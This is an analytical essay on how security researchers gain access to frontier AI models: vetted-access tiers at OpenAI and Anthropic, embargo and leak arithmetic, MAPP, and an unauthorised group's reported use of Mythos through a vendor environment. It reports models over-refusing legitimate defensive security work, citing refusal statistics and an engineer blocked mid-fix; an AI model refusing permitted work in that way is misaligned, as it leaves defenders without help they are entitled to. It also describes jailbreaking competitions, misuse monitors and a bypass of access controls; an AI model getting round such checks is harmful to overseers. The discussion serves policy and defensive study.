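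This doesn't show that mentoring caused Jawhar's success. Apart seeks out people who already have technical experience, and METR might have hired him if he had applied directly. The hackathon may have helped him only by letting METR see what he could do, which would be a reason to run more hackathons rather than hire more mentors.

Zainab Ali Majid's career shows the same difficulty. She worked in digital forensics, took part in Apart's fellowship, and then founded Asymmetric Security. She traces all her work in AI security to Apart. But AI Security Forum's *Speakers* describes Asymmetric as a company that does digital forensics with AI, so she probably needed her forensics experience as much as her new training. Another former fellow, Luke Marks, estimates that Apart saved him one and a half to two years, though he can't know how those years would have gone without it.

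Employers value competition results. In its job advertisement *AI Red Teamer*, Trajectory Labs requires successful jailbreaks and describes jailbreaking competitions as "highly valued". The job involves testing products from leading developers. Gray Swan says in *AI Red Teaming* that it has hired people directly from its Arena. But in one job advertisement, it lists Arena experience only as a plus and asks for at least a year in AI red teaming or related research.

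Corporate red teams may want skills that competitions don't test. For its *Red Team Specialist, Cyber* role, OpenAI wants people with depth in cybersecurity or in evaluating models who can judge whether a demonstrated capability is reliable and dangerous, or can turn a vague worry about risk into a repeatable test. A competitor who has broken many models may never have done either, and a mentor could help most with these skills.

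### What would show that mentoring works?

Apart, Anthropic and MATS publish what their participants achieved but don't compare them with similar people they turned away. Anthropic's figures are especially hard to interpret because the company picks the fellows, trains them and then hires some of them. There also appears to be no public data comparing mentored and unmentored people in bug bounty communities.

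A programme could test whether it helps newcomers by selecting at random among similarly qualified applicants, then following both those accepted and those rejected for two years. It would need to count jobs, papers and valid reports of flaws, and include people who dropped out. It should also record how many hours each fellow spent with a mentor, because otherwise benefits from the stipend or computing resources might be attributed to the mentor's advice.

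Suppose 30% of people would find work in AI security without mentoring, and mentoring raises this to 50%. A study comparing mentored and unmentored groups would need about 93 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A bootcamp with 12 places is too small to run this study alone, but several programmes could pool their applicants.

### What mentoring costs the mentor

The main demand on mentors is time. The summer 2025 cohort at MATS had about 1.7 scholars for each mentor, so a mentor who spent three hours a week on each scholar for ten weeks would spend about 50 hours in total. This may be why programmes look for people who need little help. MATS's *Sambhav Maheshwari, Jan Wehner*, for example, asks for applicants who can make progress "without frequent direction". This approach uses mentors' time well but excludes many of the people who most need a mentor.

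A mentor who works for a developer may also be forbidden to tell a pupil that the company already knows about the pupil's discovery. Pupils take a risk when they show unpublished findings to a mentor whose employer makes the flawed product. Anthropic avoids part of these problems by having fellows mainly use open-source models and publicly available services, so mentors can supervise most projects without sharing confidential systems.

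Mentors also take on some responsibility for what their pupils do later, and this burden is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's fellows built AI agents that found flaws worth $4.6 million in blockchain contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money. The same skill could help someone protect such contracts or steal from them. Mentors can use reference checks and interviews to exclude people with a bad record, but not to predict what an honest student will do when short of money.

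A mentor can reduce the risk of teaching attack techniques by starting pupils on systems they own or have permission to test, and by insisting that they report what they find. Refusing to teach would be safer for the mentor's reputation but would protect other people less, because a determined learner can pick up many techniques from public papers and videos, and may then have nobody to ask before testing a system without permission.

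## What early access do researchers get, and on what terms?

Some outside researchers get early access to a model to look for flaws in it. Others use the model to look for flaws in software such as an operating system or a bank's website. OpenAI pays the people in its network who test its models and has them sign a nondisclosure agreement. People who use its models to test other software usually pay OpenAI and have to prove who they are.

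### OpenAI's Red Teaming Network

OpenAI took applications for its Red Teaming Network until 1 December 2023. It sought people with proven expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest, and wanted members from many countries and backgrounds. The announcement doesn't mention an identity check, though OpenAI presumably had to identify its testers to pay them.

OpenAI picks members for each project, so joining the network does not give anyone immediate access to a model. A project may also involve a model that is already public. A member might work as little as 5 to 10 hours a year. OpenAI pays for time spent on projects, but the announcement gives no rate. In later rounds of testing, the company favours people who bring a new perspective. This probably helps it find different flaws, but a member who did well on one project can't count on being picked again.

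Members work under an NDA, which may keep their work confidential indefinitely, whereas an embargo would have an end date. Between projects, they can discuss general red teaming practices and findings with one another, as members of a community would, but presumably not anything the NDA covers.

The announcement doesn't specify how long membership lasts or how members can be removed. OpenAI has little need for a removal procedure because it can stop contacting a member. It said it might take applications again, but its page still showed them as closed in June 2026. Existing members may have kept testing models during that time, since OpenAI can work with them without reopening applications.

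### Early access for safety testing

In December 2024, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* also invited researchers with their own ideas about what to test to apply for early access to its next frontier (most capable) models. They could build an evaluation of a dangerous capability, or a controlled demonstration of how a model that reasons at length could cause serious harm. OpenAI wanted scenarios that people couldn't already carry out with widely used models. One of its examples was AgentHarm, a published set of tests that measures how harmful AI agents can be.

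This gave researchers more freedom than the Red Teaming Network, where OpenAI chooses each project's topic. But the announcement does not mention pay, an identity check, an NDA or how long access would last. An applicant hoping to publish a paper would have had to ask about all of these first.

Applications closed on 10 January 2025, and OpenAI's page still showed them as closed in July 2026. The page doesn't list the researchers OpenAI chose or their findings, so it doesn't show whether the programme uncovered flaws that OpenAI's own testing had missed. The researchers may have published their work elsewhere.

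### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI created Trusted Access for Cyber for people whose legitimate security work its models might refuse. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing login details. It also runs separate software that monitors for suspicious activity and can block a request or send it to a different model. A defender's request can trigger either safeguard or both.

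The programme grew quickly in 2026. In May, OpenAI offered vetted defenders of critical infrastructure a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks. It now calls the whole programme Daybreak Access.

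Individuals apply through ChatGPT and must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. They first turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and codes sent by email or text, and register a physical security key, a small device they use to sign in. They then prove their identity through what Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes as a government ID check and a know-your-customer check, like the one banks do before opening an account. OpenAI may still refuse someone who completes every step. Organisations apply separately and describe the work they want to do.

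Blue makes some of OpenAI's general models less likely to refuse defensive requests, such as analysing malware or checking that a fix works. Red adds models that OpenAI trained specially for security. It also covers penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits (programs that make use of a flaw). Only organisations can apply for Red, though OpenAI says some individuals may get access as an exception.

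The division between OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers is hardest on independent researchers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders, for work such as finding flaws, reviewing code and responding to incidents. But a company that receives a report may want a working exploit as proof that the flaw is serious, and OpenAI puts writing exploits under Red, which someone who works alone can't apply for.

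In late November 2026, Blue also did not cover OpenAI's newest models. It reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol or the GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI said it was working on adding Astra. Even organisations with Red needed separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's newest security model.

Users in both tiers may test only systems they own or have permission to test. They can't share or sell their access, or build it into a product for customers. Joining Daybreak doesn't stop OpenAI from storing users' prompts, so those who don't want their prompts stored have to arrange that separately.

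Organisations also accept legal terms, which appear in English in OpenAI's *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian version of an application page. These terms don't restrict publication, although they form part of a longer services agreement. They let OpenAI suspend a customer at its own discretion and without a refund. If a customer breaks the terms and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI as a result, the customer has to cover the cost, without the usual cap on its liability. This is a greater risk for a consultancy with three employees than for a large bank.

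An individual can lose access by switching off Advanced Account Security or removing their last approved key. According to OpenAI, they then have to fix the problem, prove their identity again and go through a new review, and its support staff can't overrule the result. These security rules protect a powerful tool from thieves, but someone who loses every key and recovery code may never get back into their account.

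### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began its own programme in April 2026 with one level of access, which it replaced with three on 6 October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current rules. The lowest level, Defense Access, is open to individuals, including bug bounty hunters and volunteers who maintain free software.

| Tier | Who may apply? | What work does it cover? | How soon does the developer aim to decide? |
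|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work | No target given |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks and exploit development | No target given |
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, including checking whether a reported flaw is real | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks and exploit development | Two weeks, but high demand has made it slower |
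| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | No target; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

Individuals show a passport or another government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that they protect their accounts properly. For Red Team Access, they also provide evidence of experience. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has two testers with certificates in offensive security, advertises its services publicly, and provides either a recent client reference or a redacted document from a job.

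These rules suit companies better than communities. AI Village could hardly apply for Red Team Access for everyone on its server, because Anthropic allows at most 75 users and expects them to belong to a named team. BT6 works for clients, but organisations with Red Team Access must run background checks, and some of BT6's members don't use their real names. A pseudonymous hacker can apply individually for Defense Access, but would have to tell Anthropic who they are.

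All three tiers include recent versions of Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, as well as Claude Mythos, a more powerful model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations. The programme relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so researchers testing whether Claude gives dangerous advice about biology face the same safeguards as before. Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data.

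Ordinary Defense Access approval covers an organisation's work on its own systems, as well as bug bounties and coordinated disclosure that researchers do independently. Working for a client requires another approval. For example, a researcher could look for a flaw under a company's public bounty, but would need the further approval if the company hired them to look for more. Clients may receive finished work that the researcher has reviewed, but they can't send prompts to Claude or see its raw answers.

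Anthropic keeps the data of nearly everyone in the programme to watch for misuse, and by default its rules require that people can review prompts its software flags. A researcher who asks Claude about an unfixed flaw may therefore reveal it to Anthropic before the product's maker knows about it. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Anthropic's most powerful models can keep that exemption for internal work, but independent researchers are unlikely to have one. Anthropic's description of the programme doesn't restrict publication, but applicants must also accept separate terms.

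Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It doesn't describe an appeals process. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Applicants who ask for too high a tier can still receive a lower one.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave a group of organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic chose the participants, and the project as a whole had no public application, but maintainers of open-source software could ask for access through a separate programme.

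Participants used the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits, an average of about $2 million each for 50 organisations. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic asked partners to share information with one another "to the extent they're able", which left each company to decide how much to share.

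It made sense for Anthropic to start with large organisations, because a fix by Apple or the Linux Foundation protects everyone who uses its software. But independent researchers also find flaws in this software. Unless they maintained some of it, they had no obvious way to get the model and had to compete with companies that had it.

In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, which each had to meet its security requirements. By Anthropic's own count, the first partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A flaw remains a threat until someone fixes it and users install the update.

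On 6 October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members to Specialized Access and let individuals apply for Defense Access, which includes newer versions of Mythos. In six months, access to this family of models widened from about 50 chosen organisations to anyone who could pass an identity check, although individuals' access comes with more safeguards than the original partners' does. Many outsiders received the models late, but much sooner than they might have expected in April, when Anthropic said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available.

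### The August 2026 error

On 19 August 2026, people who had passed OpenAI's checks found that Daybreak Blue had disappeared from their accounts. The OpenAI forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* has more than a dozen posts about it. One person had used Blue for one day, and others for several weeks. Another could no longer open old conversations in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users" and asked them to verify their identities again.

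Some of them tried and failed. The link in OpenAI's email gave several people an error message, and others reported that the system shut them out after three attempts. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user with more than a month in the programme reports that OpenAI's support staff confirmed that a technical issue had removed the user's access and advised reapplying. When the new application failed, the staff said they could neither change the result nor restore the earlier access.

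OpenAI has since apologised on its help page, saying it "corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access" from the affected accounts. This suggests that OpenAI may have approved some of these people by mistake, which would explain why they failed the second time. If so, it may have had good reason to withdraw their access. But its support staff don't explain the checks behind a rejection, so an honest researcher can't tell whether the problem is a blurry photograph, their country or something in their past.

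Researchers who rely on one of these programmes should have another way to finish their work in case their access ends. This matters most during coordinated disclosure, when a software company may ask for more evidence weeks after the first report. A researcher who no longer has access to the model may struggle to reproduce the result.

### Nationality and location

In June 2026, some researchers lost access to Anthropic's most powerful models because of US restrictions on foreign nationals. Claude Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only for verified organisations in the United States after a government review, according to Blasting News' *IA e cybersecurity* (2026). The personal website mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* reports that Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, was still limited to American organisations in September.

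Anthropic's October rules seem more open. They don't limit Defense Access to Americans, and they accept national identity cards, which the United States doesn't issue. Specialized Access may still be harder for foreign organisations to get, because the US government takes part in every review.

OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its help page doesn't list the excluded regions. Governments may have good reasons to keep such tools from hostile states, but a rule based on location also excludes honest people and won't stop a spy who can work through a company in an approved country.

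### Why the companies restrict access

The companies argue that a model that can find and fix flaws can also help criminals exploit them. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other models to match it soon, and wanted defenders to fix what they could before then. OpenAI makes a similar case in *Request Daybreak Access*, and admits that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

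In April, before OpenAI divided Daybreak into tiers, its researcher Fouad Matin presented the programme as a way to help every team protect its systems. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," he told reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI's later decisions are hard to reconcile with that statement, because any developer that restricts a useful tool has to favour someone. OpenAI reserved Red for organisations, and in September it limited the most advanced security features of its new model, Astra, to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI had more reason for caution than in April, since Astra was the first model it placed in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity risk.

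### What defenders complain about

Many defenders say that ordinary models refuse too often. The best figures come from *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a study by Scale AI researchers of 2,390 exchanges from a competition in which students protect live computer systems from professional attackers. The model refused outright in 12.2% of the exchanges. The rate was 43.8% for strengthening a system's settings, 34.3% for analysing malware and zero for reading logs.

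The model was 2.72 times as likely to refuse when a student used a term such as "exploit" or "payload", even if the student had explained that they were defending the system. An attacker could type the same explanation, so it is weak evidence that the request is defensive. A passport is much harder to fake, so Campbell's figures support checking identities at least as much as they support removing safeguards. The figures predate Daybreak's tiers and Anthropic's programme, so they don't show how often members of those programmes still get refusals.

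Identity checks also have drawbacks. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude to look for security problems in a product he works on. Claude found one that needed a one-line fix, and then a safeguard stopped Claude. The engineer was furious that he would have to send Anthropic his ID, let it keep his data and wait several days, and that he might still be rejected.

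Anthropic says that people don't need its programme for everyday work such as fixing known flaws, so this case looks like a failure of the ordinary safeguards. The wait may also be shorter than he feared, since Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. But two days is too long during an attack. In *The safety penalty*, on the blog of Cisco's security research group, Bianco (2026) argues that restrictive models slow down teams that have to respond to an incident at once. Such teams should ideally apply before they need the access.

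Ideally, most people would need no special access. OpenAI says in *Cyber Safety* that it wants very few users to have to join its programme. That would require safeguards that can tell a developer repairing their own website from someone attacking another person's, which is difficult when both send the same code and ask the same question.

### Researchers who move to open-weight models

Some security researchers have stopped relying on these companies and now use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Paolo Stagno of CrowdFense prefers them for research on attacks, according to Blasting News. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reports that some researchers have moved to Chinese models. Neither article gives the number of researchers who have switched.

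When researchers run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer can't read what they type or take the model away after a failed identity check. The model also behaves the same way unless they change it. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, complains that the safeguards on commercial models can change daily. But researchers have to pay for powerful computers, and the open-weight model may be worse at finding flaws than the commercial model they gave up.

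The restrictions hardly affect Giuseppe Cali, another researcher whom Blasting News mentions. He uses AI only for the first stage of working out how a program functions, and doesn't ask it to find flaws or write exploits.

Techtipsy points out that criminals can also use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Whether restricting commercial models is worthwhile therefore depends largely on how far ahead they are. If they can find flaws that no open-weight model can, keeping them from criminals gives defenders time to fix those flaws. If open-weight models are just as good, the restrictions don't hinder criminals but still make honest engineers send in a passport and wait. The companies could make their case more convincing by regularly publishing how much better their restricted models are than the best open-weight ones.

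### Do companies share unpublished research?

AI developers seem to give outside communities unpublished research much less often than they give them models. The clearest examples are reports of flaws. Before it announced Glasswing, Anthropic told the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel, many of them volunteers, about flaws that Mythos Preview had found in their software. But the maintainers needed this information to fix their software, and Anthropic wasn't asking them to help study Claude.

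For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Other researchers can't work out the document from the code, so the hash gives them no information about the flaws until Anthropic releases the details. Anyone can then repeat the calculation to check that the document hasn't changed, which lets Anthropic prove what it knew in April.

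Glasswing's partners could also learn from one another before Anthropic published its conclusions. But Anthropic chose these organisations, and everyone else, including volunteers on AI Village's server, would have had to wait for the public report that Anthropic promised within 90 days.

Companies have reasons to keep research on their own models private until they publish it. A draft may describe a flaw they haven't fixed or reveal how they train their models. Employees also risk their jobs if they share too much. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust. They allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). All three deny mishandling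 sensitive information, and in an open letter they warned that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

A developer could make early sharing safer by deciding in advance what its staff may show outsiders. For example, it could send a draft safety test to a few community members under a two-week embargo and ask them to look for mistakes. They could notice that the test measures the wrong thing without access to the unreleased model, and the developer could correct it before relying on the results.

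## What happens when something shared early leaks?

A developer that sends a draft safety test to ten outside researchers instead of one is more likely to hear about a mistake in it, but the draft is also more likely to leak. Any of the ten might forward it, lose a laptop or talk too freely at a conference. The same tradeoff applies to sharing an unreleased model or details of an unfixed flaw.

### The arithmetic of a leak

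Suppose each of n recipients leaks with probability p, independently of the others. Each keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, so all n keep it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The benefit of adding people follows the same kind of curve. The table assumes each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a draft and a 5% chance of spotting a serious mistake in it.

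| Recipients | Chance of at least one leak | Chance that someone spots the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 40 | 33% | 87% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Increasing the number of recipients from 10 to 40 raises the chance of finding the mistake by 47 percentage points and the chance of a leak by about 24. Going from 40 to 100 raises the chance of finding the mistake by only 12 more points and the chance of a leak by another 30. A developer that thinks a leak is about as bad as a missed mistake should stop well before 100.

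If each of BT6's 28 operators has a 1% chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak is 25%. Very large groups are unlikely to keep a secret even if nearly every member is careful. If the BASI server really has 40,000 members and each has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 98%.

These figures depend on two unrealistic assumptions. One is that leaks are independent. In practice, several recipients may rely on the same contractor or file-sharing service, and a single break-in there exposes them all. If each recipient's own risk stays at 1%, the formula overstates the chance of at least one leak when leaks tend to happen together. In the extreme case, where 100 recipients can leak only through one shared service, that chance is 1%, not 63%.

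The other assumption is that everyone is equally likely to leak. If some people are more likely to leak than others, the true risk is higher than the formula gives for the same average. For example, if 39 people never leak and one leaks 40% of the time, the average is 1%, but the chance of a leak is 40%, not the 33% the formula gives. Developers also tend to invite the people they trust most first. If the first 10 recipients each have a 1% chance of leaking and the next 90 each have a 2% chance, the chance that at least one of the 100 leaks is about 85%.

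Developers can also easily underestimate the risk of a leak by counting companies instead of people. If a developer shares a model with 40 companies and 25 people at each can use it, 1,000 people could leak it. Even if each has only a one in 1,000 chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

### Microsoft's early warnings to security vendors

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has a much longer record than any AI early access scheme. Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on one Tuesday a month. Attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it corrects, then attack computers that don't have the fix yet. MAPP gives security vendors details of the flaws shortly before the fixes come out, so that their products can block attacks from the moment of release.

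Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw on 13 March 2012. Two days later it learned of public code that could crash computers without the fix, according to Wee (2012), a director at the company. Details in the code appeared to match what Microsoft had told MAPP partners under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

Suspicion could also have fallen on Luigi Auriemma, who found the flaw, or on the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys flaws from researchers and had received his work. Both denied leaking it. SecurityWeek reported that the code contained markers that Microsoft's security team used. These markers pointed to the material Microsoft had shared.

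In May, Microsoft announced that one partner, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken its NDA. Wee (2012) added in *MAPP Update* that Microsoft had removed the company and strengthened its controls, but didn't describe the new controls. Microsoft also wouldn't explain how it had traced the leak or what DPTech had done, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether DPTech published the code, passed the details to someone who did, or had them stolen.

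The evidence from 2025 is weaker. That summer, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, software that organisations use to store and share documents. Microsoft had notified MAPP partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first known attempts to 7 July, and ProPublica dates the first patch to 8 July. Microsoft blamed two groups that it links to the Chinese state and a third that it believes is based in China. The third group began installing ransomware on 18 July. China denied involvement.

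Microsoft investigated whether a MAPP leak had helped the attackers, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025). Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* quotes Dustin Childs of ZDI, by then owned by the security company Trend Micro, as calling a leak from someone in the programme the "likeliest scenario".

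The timing fits his theory but doesn't prove it. A researcher had demonstrated a SharePoint attack in May at ZDI's own hacking contest, so MAPP partners weren't the only outsiders who could have known about the problem. Attackers might also have found the flaws independently. Microsoft first saw an attempt on 7 July, but attacks may have started earlier. Evidence of one before 24 June would make a MAPP leak much less likely.

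In July 2025 Microsoft nevertheless restricted programme partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). Satter reported in Reuters's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* that several Chinese firms would no longer receive proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how an attack works. Microsoft restricted these companies without publicly establishing that any of them had leaked, and it declined to reveal the status of its investigation.

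Microsoft now divides MAPP into four tiers.

| Tier | Notice before the monthly update | Who is it for? |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Partners that must report flaws to their governments, and possibly all new partners |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Partners without such a duty |
| ANS | 5 days | Experienced partners that share data on threats |
| Validate | Not stated | Partners that Microsoft invites to test its guidance |

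Microsoft's page is inconsistent about whether new partners without a reporting duty start at Entry or Entry+. Partners in the lowest tier get general information but no proof-of-concept code. The first SharePoint notice went out 14 days before the patch, nearly three times the longest notice in the table.

If a partner gets six hours' notice of a flaw, a government that demands a report from the partner can learn of the flaw at most six hours before everyone else. The short notice limits the damage even if the partner obeys the law and nobody breaks a promise, a case an NDA can't deal with. Microsoft still listed Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese firms as partners in June 2026, so it hadn't expelled them as a group.

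MAPP's history also gives a rough idea of p. Microsoft launched it in 2008 and has since sent out more than 200 monthly rounds. If 80 partners had received each round, one confirmed leak would put p at about one in 16,000 per partner per round. Over ten years, that adds up to a 45% chance of at least one leak. The true rate may be higher, because a partner that quietly passes details to a spy agency leaves no code on a public website for Microsoft to find.

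### Two weeks at most

The linux-distros mailing list relies on short embargoes. Organisations such as Debian, Red Hat and Ubuntu distribute their own versions of the free operating system Linux, so a flaw in code they share affects all of them. The list lets a researcher warn them together before the public knows. It had 21 member distributions in May 2025, according to Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*.

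Openwall, the security project that hosts the list, allows an embargo of at most 14 days and prefers less than seven. In 2012 it allowed up to 19 days for flaws reported on a Thursday or Friday. The strict 14-day rule had started to fail in practice because it could force people to publish at the end of a week (Openwall, 2012). Openwall has since returned to 14 days for everyone.

A short embargo gives each recipient less time to leak. Suppose each of the 21 distributions has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in any week. Over two weeks, the chance of at least one leak is about 4%. Over 13 weeks, roughly the 90 days that many software companies ask for, that chance rises to 24%.

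Members may tell only colleagues who need to know in order to fix the flaw or, in rare cases, protect the distribution's most important systems. They can't tell customers, and they can't ship an unexplained fix early, because an attacker might notice it. To join, a distribution must show that for at least a year it has released fixes within 10 days of flaws becoming public. Someone already on the list, or a long-standing participant in a related public list, must vouch for its representative, and people discuss each application in public.

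Members also share the work of running the list. In 2025, Amazon was responsible for watching public channels for leaks, with SUSE, a Linux company, as backup. When an embargo ends, the person who reported the flaw has to publish enough detail for non-members to fix it too, so outsiders know they will hear about the flaw within two weeks.

The main disadvantage of a two-week embargo is that it may be too short. In *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, Solar Designer (2023), the pseudonymous founder of the linux-distros list, concedes this for many processor flaws, which also affect companies used to much longer embargoes. The founder was glad that almost nobody had brought such flaws to the list, and credited "a lot of luck".

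The limit also causes trouble because it runs from the first post to the list, whether or not a fix exists. The team that maintains the kernel, the core of Linux, starts its embargoes only once a fix is available, according to a proposed change to the kernel's documentation posted on Patchew. Openwall therefore tells people who find kernel flaws to go to the kernel team first and wait for a fix before they tell the distributions. The 14 days then cover only the distribution of the fix, but the flaw is kept secret for longer than that overall.

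A longer embargo may also protect less than it seems to. In a debate about the policy, a participant who signs as Jason pointed out that attackers can read changes to Linux's public code as soon as developers make them. Once a fix is in the code, the embargo mostly delays the official announcement, so attackers who read the code learn about the flaw before users who wait for the announcement.

AI companies that run models on their own servers can change the model or its safeguards for everyone at once, so they don't need an embargo to give customers time to install a fix. But if they don't know how to fix the flaw, a 14-day limit doesn't help them much.

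### The Discord group that reached Mythos

In April 2026, people without Anthropic's approval used Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that Anthropic had given to the organisations in Project Glasswing. Bloomberg reported this on 21 April, according to The Next Web. The users belonged to a private Discord channel for gathering information about unreleased AI models, and they showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

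The group told Bloomberg that it gained access on 7 April, according to Tech Brew (2026). That was the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, two weeks before Bloomberg's story. Anthropic's published statement doesn't confirm the date. The company said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its own systems.

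Secondary accounts agree that a contractor was involved but differ on the person's relationship to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) describes one member of the group as a contractor for Anthropic, while The Next Web describes someone employed by a company that works for Anthropic. The difference matters because Anthropic could vet its own contractors directly but might have to rely on another company to vet that company's employees. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so neither version is certain.

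The group reportedly used the model for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* also repeats a source's claim that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Bloomberg's demonstration is good evidence that the group reached Mythos, but this wider claim has less support.

Anthropic was fortunate that these people wanted to see new models and were willing to talk to a journalist. A criminal or a spy would have had good reason to keep quiet, so newspaper coverage probably makes leaks of this kind look less harmful than they are.

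If each of 50 Glasswing organisations had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would have been 39%. But the reported route was through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so inviting fewer organisations to Glasswing might have made no difference. A company deciding how widely to share a model needs to count everyone who can access it, including those it doesn't name publicly.

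The harm from a leak also depends on what leaked. The reports describe people using Mythos on a company's systems, not taking a copy of it, so Anthropic could presumably cut off their access once it found them. No one can take back the details of an unfixed flaw once an outsider has read them. Fortune (2026) argued in a second article that the larger danger is the speed at which AI can now find and exploit flaws, which leaves defenders little time to react to any leak.

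### What the remedies cost honest members

The simplest remedy is to share with fewer people, but this mostly hurts newcomers, because a company that cuts its list from 40 people to 10 will probably keep those it already knows. In the example above, the cut lowers the risk of a leak from 33% to 10%, but it also lowers the chance of finding the mistake from 87% to 40%. The company could lose less of that chance by sharing with ten people first and inviting ten others only if it still has doubts.

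A shorter embargo excludes no one from the group, but it favours members with staff on call. Microsoft usually releases its updates at 10 a.m. Pacific time, so a company in Beijing that gets six hours' notice receives it in the evening. An honest vendor there has to write and test its protections overnight or leave its customers exposed for longer. Volunteers with day jobs would struggle in the same way if a finding reached them on Monday and became public on Wednesday.

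Logging who opened a document or used a model can help the company discover a leak sooner and find its source, though it doesn't prevent one. But software that searches the logs for cyberattacks might not flag someone who shouldn't have the model and is using it to build a simple website. Checking whether each account belongs to an approved person would be more useful in that case.

Honest researchers lose privacy when a company logs their work, as Anthropic does in its Cyber Verification Program. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic introduced a system for businesses that monitors automatically for misuse without retaining customers' data. Such a system could reduce that loss of privacy, but it may leave few records for an investigator who learns of a leak weeks later. A compromise for early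 access would be to delete what people typed but keep a record, for a few months, of which accounts were active and when.

A company can mark copies by giving each recipient a slightly different version of a document, so that a leaked copy can be traced to one of them. The markers in 2012 showed that the code came from Microsoft's material, but there is no public evidence that they identified DPTech. Marking works best when someone posts a file unchanged, and does little when they rewrite a finding in their own words. It can also point to an honest member whose copy was stolen. Researchers who compare notes may waste time trying to work out why their versions differ. A company should tell members that it marks copies, and ask questions about a match before accusing anyone.

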